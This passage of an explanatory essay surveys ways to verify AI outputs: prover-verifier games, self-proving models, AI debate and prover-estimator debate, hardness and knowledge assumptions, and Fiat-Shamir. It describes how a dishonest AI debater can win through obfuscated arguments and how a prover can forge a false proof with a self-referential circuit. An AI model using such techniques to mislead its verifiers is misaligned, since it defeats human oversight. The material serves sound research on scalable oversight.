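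A trained verifier can also fail without any attack if the questions are too hard for it. *Trust but Verify* (2026) tested language models as both prover and verifier, with no further training and no claim of formal soundness. It reports that the verifier's verdicts were close to chance on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions.

One response is to define soundness more strictly. In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution to every problem, whoever or whatever wrote it, with no error allowed. A trained network does not necessarily meet this definition, and nobody can test 10^940 texts to find out whether it does.

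The choice of provers matters even without a trained verifier. For proofs that a server ran a particular model, *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* defines several levels of soundness. The weakest covers a server that runs a different model and honestly submits the record of that run. A stronger one covers a server that submits any made-up record whose final output matches the other model's. A scheme could meet the weakest definition and still fail against a server that forges its records.

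### Models that prove their own answers

In *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024) train only the prover. A person writes the verifier for a particular function F* and proves that it is statistically sound, meaning that on every input, a wrong answer passes with probability at most s, even if the prover knows the verifier's code.

As a test, Amit and colleagues trained a model to compute greatest common divisors and prove its answers. A small case shows how such a proof can work. Suppose the model claims that the greatest common divisor of 210 and 45 is 15, and supplies the numbers −1 and 5 as proof. The verifier checks that 15 divides both 210 and 45, and that

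−1 × 210 + 5 × 45 = 15.

Any common divisor of 210 and 45 also divides the left-hand side, so it divides 15 and cannot be larger than 15. If the model output 5 instead, it would need two integers that make the sum equal 5. None exist, because the sum is always a multiple of 15, so even the most capable prover would fail.

The model can learn by imitating accepted proofs, and then by reinforcement learning that updates it only when the verifier accepts. Optimizing for acceptance in this way exposes the weaknesses of a trained verifier, but if the verifier is sound, the model can raise its acceptance rate appreciably only by proving correct answers more often.

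Amit and colleagues call a model β-self-proving if the verifier accepts its answers with probability at least β on inputs drawn from a given distribution. Such a model is correct with probability at least β − s, where s is the verifier's soundness error. If β is 0.9 and s is 2^-40, the user may have to discard a tenth of the answers but will almost never accept a wrong one. Poor training lowers β but does not change s. The model's guarantee is an average over inputs, while the verifier's holds for every input.

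### Debate and flaws that nobody can find

Writing a sound verifier is much harder when the answer depends on human judgement. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate, in which two AI models argue for opposing answers and a person judges. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reviews experiments in which judges were more accurate with two debaters than with a single model that had to defend the wrong answer half the time.

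In the recursive form of debate, one model breaks its claim into smaller claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for the judge to check. The judge reads only a small part of the argument and relies on the honest debater to find the false part. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that debate assumes one of the two models argues for the correct answer. The original analysis also gave the debaters unlimited computing power, so an honest debater could always find the flaw.

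With realistic debaters, an honest model can lose even when the question is easy. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a 2020 forum post by Beth Barnes. Let x be the product of two large random primes, and suppose the dishonest debater claims that x is prime. Both debaters can quickly show that this is false using the Miller–Rabin test, which detects composite numbers without finding their factors. The dishonest debater still argues that x is prime by splitting the possible factors into ranges and claiming that none of the ranges contains a factor of x.

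If x has 2,048 bits, its smaller prime factor is below 2^1024, or about 10^308. Suppose the dishonest debater splits this range into ten parts, then splits whichever part its opponent disputes into ten again, and so on. After about 308 rounds a single number remains, and the judge divides x by it. The honest debater wins only if that number is the factor, so it has to pick the right part every time. Random guessing succeeds with probability about 10^-308. A reliable method would amount to factoring x, and no published method can factor such a number in a feasible time on existing computers. After one wrong choice, every remaining claim is true, and the judge sees no error.

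The judge could run the Miller–Rabin test here too, but debate is meant for questions where the judge has no such shortcut. Barnes called this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it had also come up in her experiments with debate.

Hardness therefore helps the dishonest side in this debate, whereas in an argument system it protects soundness. Brassard and Crépeau's protocol was sound because a cheating prover would have had to factor large numbers quickly. In the debate about x, the honest side has to do the factoring and the dishonest side only has to divide ranges into ten parts, so a larger x would only help the dishonest side.

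In 2024 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras avoided the problem with doubly-efficient debate, in which both debaters run in polynomial time and the judge does much less work. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version with cross-examination. At each step of the computation, one debater states the probability of the next bit. If the other debater accepts that probability, the protocol draws the bit and moves on. Otherwise the debate stops and the judge checks the disputed step. An efficient honest debater can always win because it only has to check individual steps as they come up.

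The drawback is that the debaters must write out the whole argument in a form that people could judge. This rules out an argument that covers 10^308 possible factors, but it also rules out convenient summaries. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, a model that writes software would have to document in full why every piece of its code works.

### Prover–estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover–estimator debate to keep the efficiency of recursion without requiring the honest side to find the flaw. The prover still breaks its claim into q smaller claims, but the other model, the estimator, only assigns each one a probability. The prover then chooses a claim to examine further and labels its estimate too high or too low. If the direction is right, the prover earns a reward that grows with the size of the estimate's error.

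In the primality debate, the estimator can say that exactly one of the ten ranges contains a factor and give each range a probability of 0.1. These estimates are consistent with its view that x is not prime. If the prover cannot locate the factor either, it will probably choose a range without one, where the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the prover does the same in the next round, the error falls to 0.01, so a dishonest prover gains very little.

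But the same strategy also works against an honest prover. If x is prime, the estimator could still say that one of the ten ranges contains a factor. Each estimate would again be off by only 0.1, but the overall verdict would now be completely wrong. The theorem therefore needs a condition called stability. A breakdown into smaller claims is ρ-stable if, whenever the answer to each smaller claim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. When all ten claims must hold, ρ is 10. For a majority verdict, ρ can be much lower. If two thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, overturning the majority requires reversing a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are.

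The theorem has two parts. For a debate with d levels, an honest prover has an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) against any estimator, on nearly all questions, provided that it can answer every smaller claim and that its breakdown is stable. For any prover there is also an estimator, not much larger than the prover, that limits the prover's average payoff over the questions to

Pr[the prover's answer is correct] / ρ^(d+1) + η,

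where η is a small error that a larger estimator can reduce. A prover that answers 60% of questions correctly can therefore earn at most 60% of the honest payoff, plus η. This second part, the soundness guarantee, does not require stability. If a true claim has only unstable arguments, the protocol rejects it.

The estimator's size includes a factor of 2^(3q), which is 64 for two smaller claims and over a billion for ten, so q has to be small. The theorem also shows only that a suitable estimator exists. Nobody can run the procedure that the proof uses to build it, because each step requires the true answers. In practice, training would have to find the estimator.

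Even then, the guarantee is about average payoffs. Provers trained to equilibrium answer nearly all questions correctly, but the judge can still be wrong on a particular question. An earlier preprint of the theorem defined stability incorrectly, and three researchers who later joined the author list found and fixed the error. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) criticises these average-case guarantees and the weaker kind of equilibrium behind them, and offers a simpler protocol for the same class of stable problems.

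### One prover instead of two

Chen and colleagues wrote *How to Avoid Debate*, published in July 2026, because debate requires two equally able models with the right incentives, one of which tells the truth. For robust computations, whose outcome survives changes to a fraction ε of the human answers, their most efficient single-prover protocol uses Kilian's:

1. The prover carries out the computation, lists every question to the human with its answer, and sends the root of a Merkle tree over the list.
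2. The prover uses Kilian's protocol to show that the computation, given the answers on that list, produces the claimed outcome.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random, has the prover open them, and puts those questions to the human.

If the claimed outcome is false, robustness means that more than a fraction ε of the listed answers must be wrong. The chance that all 2/ε checks miss them is at most (1 − ε)^(2/ε), which is below 0.14. With ε at 1%, that takes 200 questions, and 2,800 questions would bring the chance below 2^-40. The Merkle tree stops the prover from changing its answers afterwards, so the hardness assumption again restricts a cheating prover. No second model has to find the wrong answers.

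Chen and colleagues also cover computations that are not robust, if the outside source follows a low-degree polynomial. A database can be put into this form, but human judgement has no known structure of this kind. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes all its queries and another that encodes all the answers, and the verifier compares them with the source at one random point. Different low-degree polynomials agree at very few points, so a single query exposes a false list of answers with near certainty. The protocol relies on the hardness of finding short integer solutions to linear equations.

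Guan and colleagues removed the cryptography from the robust case by making rewinding part of the protocol. In Kilian's protocol, rewinding is only a thought experiment in the security proof, but here the verifier restores the AI's saved state between questions. The AI therefore cannot adapt its answers to earlier questions, and the protocol needs no Merkle tree. In an experiment with up to 67 million calls to an image classifier, the verifier made a median of about 76 calls, at a soundness error of 2^-40.

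The guarantee holds even against a prover with unlimited computing power, but only if the verifier can restore the prover's entire memory. It therefore does not cover an AI agent that can save notes on an outside server. This memory restriction is easier to enforce than one based on a model family because it depends on the machine the AI runs on, not on what the AI has learned.

### The need for a formal statement

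All of these worst-case guarantees require someone to write the question as a computation. Amit and colleagues need a function F* and a verifier designed for it. Chen and colleagues allow human judgement inside the computation, but the verifier still needs a description of the procedure that determines what to ask and how to combine the answers.

Guan and colleagues give the example of an AI that reads hundreds of pages of company records and decides which laws the company has broken. One procedure could split the records into 1,000 passages, ask an expert whether each one shows a violation, and report a violation if any answer is yes. This procedure is precise enough for a proof but not robust. If one email contains the only evidence, changing one answer in 1,000 reverses the outcome, and random checks will probably miss the change.

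Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, for example by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against occasional human mistakes but helps little in the email case. With five experts per passage, a cheating prover needs to falsify only three of the 5,000 answers, and a verifier that makes 2/ε checks would have to ask more than 3,300 of the questions itself.

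Trained verifiers can handle questions that have no such procedure. Hammond and Adam-Day assumed that turning their programming tasks into formal specifications was impractical, and training with Kirchner and colleagues' method requires only problems with known answers. But trained verifiers have no guarantee against provers unlike those in training. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and prover–estimator debate for the parts that depend on uncertain evidence.

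The hardest case is a task that people want an AI to do because they do not know how to do it themselves. The verifier then has no description of the computation, and Chen and colleagues leave open whether any protocol could work.

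## The unproved assumptions behind the guarantee

The argument's fourth premise is that the hardness assumption is true. Kilian's soundness theorem is that cheating is hard if collisions are hard to find. An AI that regularly convinced the verifier of false claims would therefore refute the assumption without contradicting the theorem. Because the theorem protects the verifier only if the assumption is true, the assumption needs its own evidence. The best evidence would be a proof, but nobody has proved any of the assumptions that practical argument systems use.

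### What a proof would have to show

A proof that collision-resistant hash functions exist would also prove that P ≠ NP, which is still an open question. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which every "yes" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Suppose P = NP and the verifier has drawn a hash function that compresses 64 bytes to 32. A collision is a pair of different 64-byte inputs with the same hash, or 1,024 bits in total. Whether some collision starts with the bit 0 is an NP question, because anyone can check such a collision by computing two hashes. An attacker could therefore get the answer quickly, fix the first bit accordingly, ask about the second bit, and have a complete collision after 1,024 questions. Andrews (2011), in *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds*, uses the same idea to show that if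 P = NP, an efficient algorithm can invert any efficiently computable function.

So collision resistance requires P ≠ NP, but it also requires more. Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, described five possible worlds, any of which might be ours:

- **Algorithmica:** P = NP, or something nearly as strong holds, and the attack above works.
- **Heuristica:** NP problems have hard cases, but a randomly chosen case is easy. A verifier that drew its hash function at random would almost always draw a weak one.
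- **Pessiland:** Random cases can be hard, but there are no one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert. As Computational Complexity's *Impagliazzo's Five Worlds* (2004) explains, people could create hard problems, but not hard problems whose solutions they know.
- **Minicrypt:** One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange secrets over an open channel, does not.
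- **Cryptomania:** Public-key encryption exists too.

Collision resistance is impossible in the first three worlds because it needs one-way functions. If someone could invert the hash function above, they could hash a random input and invert the result. An average hash value has 2^256 matching inputs, so the inversion would almost certainly return a different input, and the two would collide.

Minicrypt may not be enough either. AI Frontiers' *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (2026) lists cryptographic hashes among the tools that would still work in Minicrypt. But Holmgren and Lombardi's *Cryptographic Hashing From Strong One-Way Functions* (2018) describes building collision-resistant functions from one-way functions as a long-standing open problem. In 1998, Daniel Simon showed that the standard method, which uses the one-way function only as a black box, cannot work.

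P versus NP was still open in early December 2026. A proof that one-way functions exist would also prove P ≠ NP, so their existence was unproved too. Experts disagree about how long this will last. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow expects never to see a proof of P ≠ NP, by "man or machine", as he wrote on 3 December in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Such a proof would have to show that every efficient algorithm fails, and Fortnow sees no good approach. A week earlier, Aaronson had written in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026) that a proof "is not far".

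Aaronson had just seen AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI prove VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that theorists had regarded as a warm-up for it since the late 1970s. That proof also had to rule out infinitely many methods, because it had to show that no small circuit of additions and multiplications computes a certain function of a matrix. Fortnow's argument is weaker than it would have been a month earlier. But even a proof of P ≠ NP would exclude only Algorithmica and leave the fourth premise unproved.

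Hardness assumptions that experts find plausible can also prove false. In October 2026 an OpenAI model refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, roughly the conjecture that deciding whether a logical formula with n variables can be true takes time exponential in n. Aaronson (2026) reports in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* that he lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% as a result, then raised it to 96% after the proof of VP ≠ VNP.

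The refutation has no practical use, however. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm tries every possibility on any formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, which includes every formula a computer could store. P = NP could be equally harmless if the algorithm were slow enough. The cryptographer Nicky Mouha, quoted by Basu and Sabin (2026) in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, expects that P = NP would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory but "not necessarily broken in practice". Conversely, a hash family might be secure for all sufficiently long outputs and still be weak at 32 bytes.

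### Who counts as knowing a collision

Even a proof that secure hash families exist would not cover SHA-256 or the other hash functions in use. Each of those is a single fixed function, so a short program exists that prints a collision for it. Rogaway found no convincing way to regard such a function as a random draw from a family. The constant that starts every SHA-1 computation is a poor candidate for the random choice, because it doesn't look random and a method for finding collisions would probably work for other constants too.

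One could also let the output length vary. A program can store only finitely many collisions, so there may be no single program that finds them at every length. That restores a meaningful definition, but users of SHA-256 depend on one length, and Rogaway thought this approach moved the theory further from real hash functions.

The remaining claim is that nobody knows a program that prints a collision. AI systems make "nobody" hard to interpret. Suppose a company has trained a model that would find a SHA-256 collision after a week of computing, but no one has asked it to. No person knows a collision, and arguably the model doesn't yet know one either, but the company could get one by running the model.

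Security depends on whether anyone possesses, in Rogaway's sense, the means to produce a collision with a feasible amount of computation. The claim that no one does is harder to support than the claim that no cryptographer knows an attack, because the first claim covers every model on every company's servers, including unreleased ones, and can become false when a training run finishes.

Rogaway's explicit reductions work regardless of who counts as a knower, because anyone who runs a cheating AI can use it to find a collision. Rogaway also pointed out that such a theorem is useful while the underlying mathematical question is still open. If people take another hundred years to learn how to factor huge numbers, signature schemes with an explicit reduction from factoring are safe until then.

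However, the reduction does not help the person being cheated detect the false proof. In the example with 384 openings, someone who receives one false proof has a root and 384 openings that all lead to it, but these need not contain a collision. To extract one, the reduction has to rewind the prover many times, which only someone with access to the prover can do. The theorem also does not help anyone choose a hash function. Rogaway acknowledged that his approach gives no guidance on which functions will resist attack, and by then researchers had already successfully attacked MD5 and SHA-1.

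### Assumptions that an attacker can disprove

Anyone who finds a hash collision can publish it, and everyone else can check it in moments. In 2003 Moni Naor proposed classifying assumptions by how easily a successful attacker could prove them false. Under the definition now common, an assumption is falsifiable if an efficient referee can play a game with the attacker and decide who won. The assumption is that no efficient attacker wins noticeably more often than by chance.

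Rothblum and Vadhan build a referee of this kind into their definition of a cryptographic primitive. For collision resistance, the referee draws on the order of 1/ε random keys, each of which selects a function from the family, and the attacker wins by finding a collision under at least one of them. An attacker who can break one key in a thousand will therefore probably win if the referee draws a few thousand. For factoring, the referee multiplies random primes and gives the attacker the product to factor.

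An AI developer can play these games against a new model. If the model wins, the assumption is false, but if it loses, the developer learns only that this model failed with the computing time and instructions it had.

Kilian's interactive protocol needs only collision resistance, which is falsifiable. One might hope for a non-interactive argument with equally modest requirements. In 2011, however, Craig Gentry and Daniel Wichs showed that the usual kind of reduction cannot prove such an argument sound for all of NP from any falsifiable assumption. They considered a prover that sees the public parameters, chooses a claim and sends one message much shorter than the certificate. The reduction may use the prover only as a black box. Their proof goes roughly as follows:

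1. Take an NP problem for which efficient algorithms cannot distinguish random true claims from random false ones, even with a good deal of extra time.
2. Consider a cheating prover with unlimited time. Because proofs are short, it can search all possible proofs. Gentry and Wichs showed that it can choose accepting proofs of false claims so that no efficient algorithm can distinguish the results from true claims with honest proofs.
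3. A black-box reduction must work with any successful cheat, including this one. With its help, the reduction wins the referee's game.
4. Replace the cheat with an efficient program that generates true claims together with their certificates and proves them honestly. The reduction and the referee are both efficient, so neither can detect the replacement, and the reduction still wins.
5. The reduction and the honest program now form an efficient algorithm that wins the game. The assumption was therefore false all along.

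The fourth step depends on falsifiability, because a referee with unlimited time could detect the replacement. The result itself assumes that sufficiently hard NP problems exist. It shows only that one standard way of proving SNARKs secure is unavailable, not that any SNARK is insecure.

The obstacle also applies only to certificates. In 2021 Arka Rai Choudhuri, Abhishek Jain and Zhengzhong Jin constructed short non-interactive arguments for polynomial-time computations from the falsifiable assumption that learning with errors is hard. Their result covers the claim that a known program returns 7 on a known input, but not the claim that some secret input makes it return 7. Practical SNARKs usually handle both kinds of claim, and their designers either treat a hash function as random or make a knowledge assumption.

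### Knowledge assumptions

A knowledge assumption is that anyone who can produce a certain kind of object must also "know" how it was made. Ivan Damgård introduced an early example in 1991. In a version with small numbers, all arithmetic uses remainders modulo 23, and someone publishes the numbers 2 and 8. The secret exponent is 3, since 8 = 2^3. Someone who hasn't been told the exponent must then produce a pair (c, c′) in which c′ is the remainder of c^3.

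One easy method is to pick any number s, say 5, and raise both published numbers to that power. The remainder of 2^5 is 9, and the remainder of 8^5 is 16. The pair (9, 16) is valid because the remainder of 9^3 is also 16. The assumption is that there is essentially no other method when the numbers are realistic, meaning hundreds of digits long. Formally, for every efficient algorithm that outputs valid pairs, there is an efficient extractor that receives the same inputs and coin flips and outputs s.

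In a SNARK, the prover's message contains objects of this kind, and the extractor recovers the values the prover used to build them. If the proof is valid, those values either form a certificate for the claim or break a second, falsifiable assumption. A false claim has no certificate, so a cheating prover must break one of the two assumptions.

No efficient referee can test the knowledge assumption. To refute it, someone would have to present an algorithm that outputs valid pairs and show that no extractor exists for that algorithm. The pairs alone are not evidence against the assumption, since anyone can make them by the easy method.

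For an AI prover, the assumption is that an efficient extractor could recover s from the computation of any trained network that outputs valid pairs, even if no one understands the network. The assumption doesn't include a way to build the extractor. Rogaway's approach therefore doesn't apply here, because someone whose AI forged a proof would have the forger but not the extractor, and so might have no way to break the second assumption.

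Knowledge assumptions can also fail when a prover receives advice in advance. In 2014 Bitansky, Canetti, Omer Paneth and Alon Rosen showed that some broad ones fail if strong program obfuscation is possible, because the advice can then be a scrambled program that outputs valid objects and conceals how it makes them. Like such advice, a model's weights are a long string that an earlier process produced and that people cannot easily read. Ordinary training gives no particular reason to expect such a program in the weights, but an assumption that covers every possible set of weights has to rule one out.

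### Assumptions by family

The main families of succinct arguments combine these assumptions in different ways. The table uses three more terms. A discrete logarithm is the exponent s that someone must recover from g and g^s. A pairing is an operation on points of certain elliptic curves that lets a verifier check products of hidden exponents. A short integer solution is a list of small whole numbers that satisfies a given system of linear equations modulo some number.

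| Family | Falsifiable part | Further assumption when non-interactive | Shor's quantum algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash-based | Collisions are hard to find | The hash function behaves like a random one | Does not apply |
| Pairing-based | Discrete logarithms and related problems are hard | A knowledge assumption, or attackers use the curve only through its basic operations | Breaks it |
| Lattice-based | Short integer solutions are hard to find | The hash function behaves like a random one, or a lattice knowledge assumption | Does not apply |

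Pairings make proofs very small. In the system Jens Groth published in 2016, a proof is three curve points, around 200 bytes, compared with 369 kB for the Kilian example. But someone has to generate the public parameters from secret random numbers, and anyone who keeps or steals those numbers, including an AI, can forge proofs without solving a hard problem.

The families also differ in how much structure an attacker can exploit. AI Frontiers argues that there are many ways to scramble an input thoroughly, so it would be surprising if every one-way function could be undone. Public-key encryption depends on a few highly structured operations, and a single discovery could break every system that uses one of them. Pairing-based arguments share this risk because they need the structure of elliptic curves. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December that tests of unreleased models had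 exposed mathematical weaknesses in some internet cryptography, which they did not name. A hash-based argument can switch to another hash function if its current one fails. This flexibility favours hash-based systems against a prover that can do new mathematics, although it isn't evidence that any particular hash function is secure.

A knowledge assumption can fail even if the related computational problem remains hard, as happened in lattice-based cryptography. In 2024 Thomas Debris-Alazard, Pouria Fallahpour and Damien Stehlé described an efficient quantum algorithm that generates instances of learning with errors without knowing their solutions. Several lattice-based SNARKs had relied on the assumption that this was impossible. The algorithm does not forge proofs, but it invalidates the security arguments that ruled out forgery by quantum provers in those systems.

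### Proofs that need no hardness assumption

Some interactive protocols do not need the fourth premise. One is the sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1990. It lets a verifier check the sum of a polynomial over a huge number of inputs while evaluating the polynomial only once. All arithmetic is done in a finite field F, such as the integers modulo a prime.

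A small example is the polynomial g(x, y) = 3xy + x + 2, with arithmetic modulo 101. When x and y are each 0 or 1, its four values are 2, 2, 3 and 6, which sum to 13. Suppose a cheating prover claims the sum is 14.

In the first round, the prover has to send the polynomial in x that results from adding the cases y = 0 and y = 1. The correct one is 5x + 4, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 13. The verifier would see that 13 doesn't match the claim, so a cheating prover sends a different polynomial, such as 6x + 4, whose values add up to 14.

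The verifier then picks a random x, say 7. The cheating prover's polynomial gives 46, and the correct one gives 39. The prover must then defend the false claim that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 46. It sends a polynomial in y, the verifier picks a random y, and the verifier computes g at that single point to check the result.

The cheat escapes the first round only if the two polynomials agree at the random x. They differ by x, so they agree only at x = 0, which has probability 1/101. In general, suppose each variable appears in g with degree at most d. If the current claim is false, a polynomial that passes the verifier's check must differ from the correct one. Their difference is a nonzero polynomial of degree at most d, so it has at most d roots. The chance that the verifier's random choice hits one is at most

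d/|F|,

where |F| is the number of elements in the field. If the choice misses every root, the next claim is false too. With v variables there are v rounds, so the total error is at most vd/|F|.

For 40 variables, the sum has 2^40 terms, about a trillion. With degree 3 and a field of about 2^128 elements, the error is at most 120/2^128, or about 2^-121. The prover sends four 16-byte field elements per round, 2,560 bytes in total. With a field of only 2^31 elements, the bound would be about one in 18 million, so the field has to be large.

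The proof does not limit the prover's computing time, so it holds regardless of whether P = NP, whether the prover has a quantum computer, or what mathematics an AI might discover. It assumes only that the prover cannot predict the verifier's next random choice.

In 2008 Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum used sumcheck to build a protocol for verifying whole computations, now known as GKR. The protocol represents a computation as a layered circuit and encodes the values in each layer as a polynomial. The prover starts with a claim about the output, and one run of sumcheck reduces it to a claim about the layer before. Repeating this for each layer leaves a claim about the input, which the verifier checks directly.

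In the standard version, a circuit with 100 layers of 2^20 gates each needs 4,100 rounds, because each layer takes 40 rounds of sumcheck and one more to merge two claims into one. The prover sends about 226 kB, and with the same large field, the error is below 2^-114. If each round takes 50 milliseconds over a network, the delays alone exceed three minutes. A circuit with a billion layers would need about 41 billion rounds, so GKR suits wide, shallow circuits much better than long sequential programs. The wiring also has to be regular enough for the verifier to evaluate its description quickly.

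Reading the input can also take a lot of computation. If the claim is that a neural network with 100 billion weights produced a certain output, the weights are part of the input, and the verifier has to process all of them. A conventional network uses each weight roughly once for every token it generates, so for a short answer the verifier would save little work over running the network itself. If the weights are secret, the verifier can't read them at all. Usually, the prover instead commits to the secret values and opens the commitment at the point the verifier needs. The commitment must be much smaller than the data to keep the exchange short, so two different sets of values can share one commitment, and soundness again depends on the prover being unable to find them.

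## Proofs that treat the hash function as random

The Fiat–Shamir transform replaces the verifier's random challenges with hashes of the transcript, so GKR does not need thousands of rounds of communication over a network. Most deployed SNARKs use this transform, so their soundness depends on whether the hashes work as well as random challenges from a verifier.

The usual evidence that these SNARKs are sound is a proof in the random oracle model, which replaces the hash function with a truly random function that everyone can only query. Such a proof covers every prover that learns about the function by submitting inputs and reading outputs. A real prover, human or AI, can also read the hash function's code. "The theorem covers every efficient prover" is therefore a weaker guarantee for these SNARKs than for Kilian's interactive protocol. In 2025 three cryptographers published an attack that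 exploits this difference.

### What the model covers

A random oracle gives every possible input its own independent, random output. Nobody could write such a function down, since a table for 32-byte inputs alone would have 2^256 rows. In the model, everyone therefore sends their inputs to an outside party, the oracle, which always gives the same answer to the same input. In practice, engineers replace the oracle with a function such as SHA-256, which a short program can compute.

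Cryptographers use the model because it makes a general proof possible. David Pointcheval and Jacques Stern gave the first one for Fiat–Shamir in 1996. For a protocol with a single challenge, the argument turns a prover that cheats without interaction into one that cheats a live verifier:

1. Run the cheating prover and answer its queries with random values.
2. Guess which query contains the first message of the false proof that the prover will eventually publish.
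3. Send that message to the live verifier and receive its coins.
4. Give those coins to the cheating prover as the oracle's answer to the query.

If the prover makes T queries, the guess is right about once in T runs, so the chance of a false proof is at most about T times the interactive protocol's error. For example, with an error of 2^-128 and 2^80 queries, this bound is about 2^-48.

Protocols with many rounds have a similar bound. Cascudo, Hazay and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Security Analysis of Longfellow ZK*, analysed Longfellow, a system from Google that combines GKR with hash-based commitments. Against an attacker of size T, who can make at most T queries, they bound the error by

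T · ε + (9/2) · T²/2^κ,

where ε is the largest error in any single round and κ is the length of the hash in bits. The second term covers collisions. The theorem needs no hardness assumption, so in the model an AI could compute for as long as it liked between queries and gain nothing. Only the number of queries matters.

With SHA-256, the last step of the argument is impossible because a prover that has the code computes the output itself, and nobody can make SHA-256 return the live verifier's coins instead. This removes a protection of Kilian's interactive protocol, in which anyone who has a cheating AI can use it to find a hash collision. No comparable procedure is known for Fiat–Shamir with an ordinary hash function, so an AI could forge a proof without giving anyone a collision or the solution to any other hard problem.

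The model also leaves out statements about computations that include the hash function. Arnon and Yogev (2025), in *Towards a White-Box Secure Fiat-Shamir Transformation*, point out that the security proof fixes the interactive protocol before introducing the oracle. The computation that the prover makes claims about therefore has no access to the oracle. Once a short program replaces the oracle, that computation can include the program.

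Many systems deliberately prove computations that include the hash function. To compress a thousand proofs into one, a prover can show that a verifier accepted all thousand, and running that verifier means computing its hashes. Matthew Green explains on the blog Cryptography Engineering that the random oracle model cannot express such recursive proofs, because no program for the verifier could contain the oracle.

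Letting the computation query the oracle does not solve the problem. In *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist*, Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved that for some t-step computations that query the oracle, the verifier needs a number of queries at least proportional to t, which is no better than repeating the computation. Their proof relies on the fact that changing the oracle's answer at one random input can change the correct result, and a verifier that makes few queries will almost certainly miss the change. Designers of recursive systems therefore replace the oracle with a real hash function before they analyse the recursion, and assume that the system stays secure.

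### Protocols that researchers built to fail

In 1998 Ran Canetti, Oded Goldreich and Shai Halevi showed that this assumption can be false by constructing schemes that are secure with a random oracle but insecure with every real hash function. Boaz Barak in 2001, and Shafi Goldwasser and Yael Kalai in 2003, found interactive protocols that are sound when a live verifier sends the challenges but become unsound after the Fiat–Shamir transform, whichever hash function the prover uses.

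Arnon and Yogev show the trick with a toy protocol based mainly on Barak's. The prover names a program and claims that some input makes it output y. The prover commits to the input, the verifier sends a random challenge, and the prover then reveals the input. The verifier accepts if the program outputs either y or a 0 followed by the challenge. Allowing the second output is harmless with a live verifier, because the prover must fix the program and its input before the challenge exists. After the Fiat–Shamir transform, the challenge is a hash, and the prover can choose a program that computes it.

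No sensible designer would include the second rule, and engineers mostly ignored these examples. In a 2019 result closer to practice, James Bartusek, Liron Bronfman, Justin Holmgren, Fermi Ma and Ron Rothblum attacked the Fiat–Shamir version of Kilian's own protocol, though they still built the Merkle tree from a collision-resistant hash function contrived to make the attack work. Collision resistance is enough for Kilian's interactive protocol, but the attack shows that it is not enough for the non-interactive version.

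### A circuit that computes its own challenge

*How to Prove False Statements* (Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov, 2025) presents an attack on a standard, unaltered protocol. The protocol combines GKR with a commitment to the prover's secret input, and variants of it are in commercial use.

The verifier holds a digest of the circuit, meaning a short hash that identifies it. The prover sends the claimed output y and a commitment α to the secret input w. GKR then encodes the output as a polynomial and starts with a claim about that polynomial's value at a random point r. In the Fiat–Shamir version,

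r = h(digest, y, α),

where h is the hash function. (If the circuit has a public input, it goes into the hash too.)

A prover can get away with a false output only if the polynomials for the true and false outputs agree at r. In Cryptography Engineering's *How to prove false statements? (Part 3)*, Green calls such a value a weak challenge. When a live verifier chooses r from a field of 2^128 elements, a weak challenge is extremely unlikely.

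A cheating prover would like to build a circuit whose true output makes r weak. The obvious difficulty is that r depends on the circuit. If the prover computes r and writes it into the circuit, the digest changes and so does r. Khovratovich and colleagues avoid the circle by writing the hash function into the circuit and supplying the digest later, as the secret input:

1. Build a circuit C* that treats its secret input w as a digest, computes the commitment α to w, computes γ = h(w, (0, 0), α), and outputs the pair (γ, γ − 1).
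2. Compute the digest of the finished circuit and use it as w.
3. Claim that C* outputs (0, 0) on some secret input, and send the commitment α.

The claim is false for every w, because γ and γ − 1 are never both 0. But the verifier's challenge r is now the hash of the circuit's digest, the claimed output (0, 0) and α. Inside the circuit, γ is the hash of the same three things, so r = γ.

Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 101 and the hash is 37. The true output is then (37, 36). GKR encodes a pair of outputs as the straight line that takes the first value at X = 0 and the second at X = 1, which here is 37 − X. The line for the claimed output (0, 0) is 0 everywhere. The two lines agree only at X = 37, which is the point the verifier checks. The prover's remaining claim, that the circuit's output line is 0 at 37, is therefore true, so the prover follows the honest instructions from there and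 the verifier accepts with probability 1.

The forgery takes about as much work as an honest proof of the same size. It doesn't require collisions, searching or guessing, so a longer hash would not prevent it. The attack works for every choice of h, provided the permitted circuits are deep enough to compute both h and the commitment. The interactive protocol remains sound because a live verifier chooses r at random, so r would equal γ with probability only 1/101 in the example and about 2^-128 in practice.

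### From a useless falsehood to a useful one

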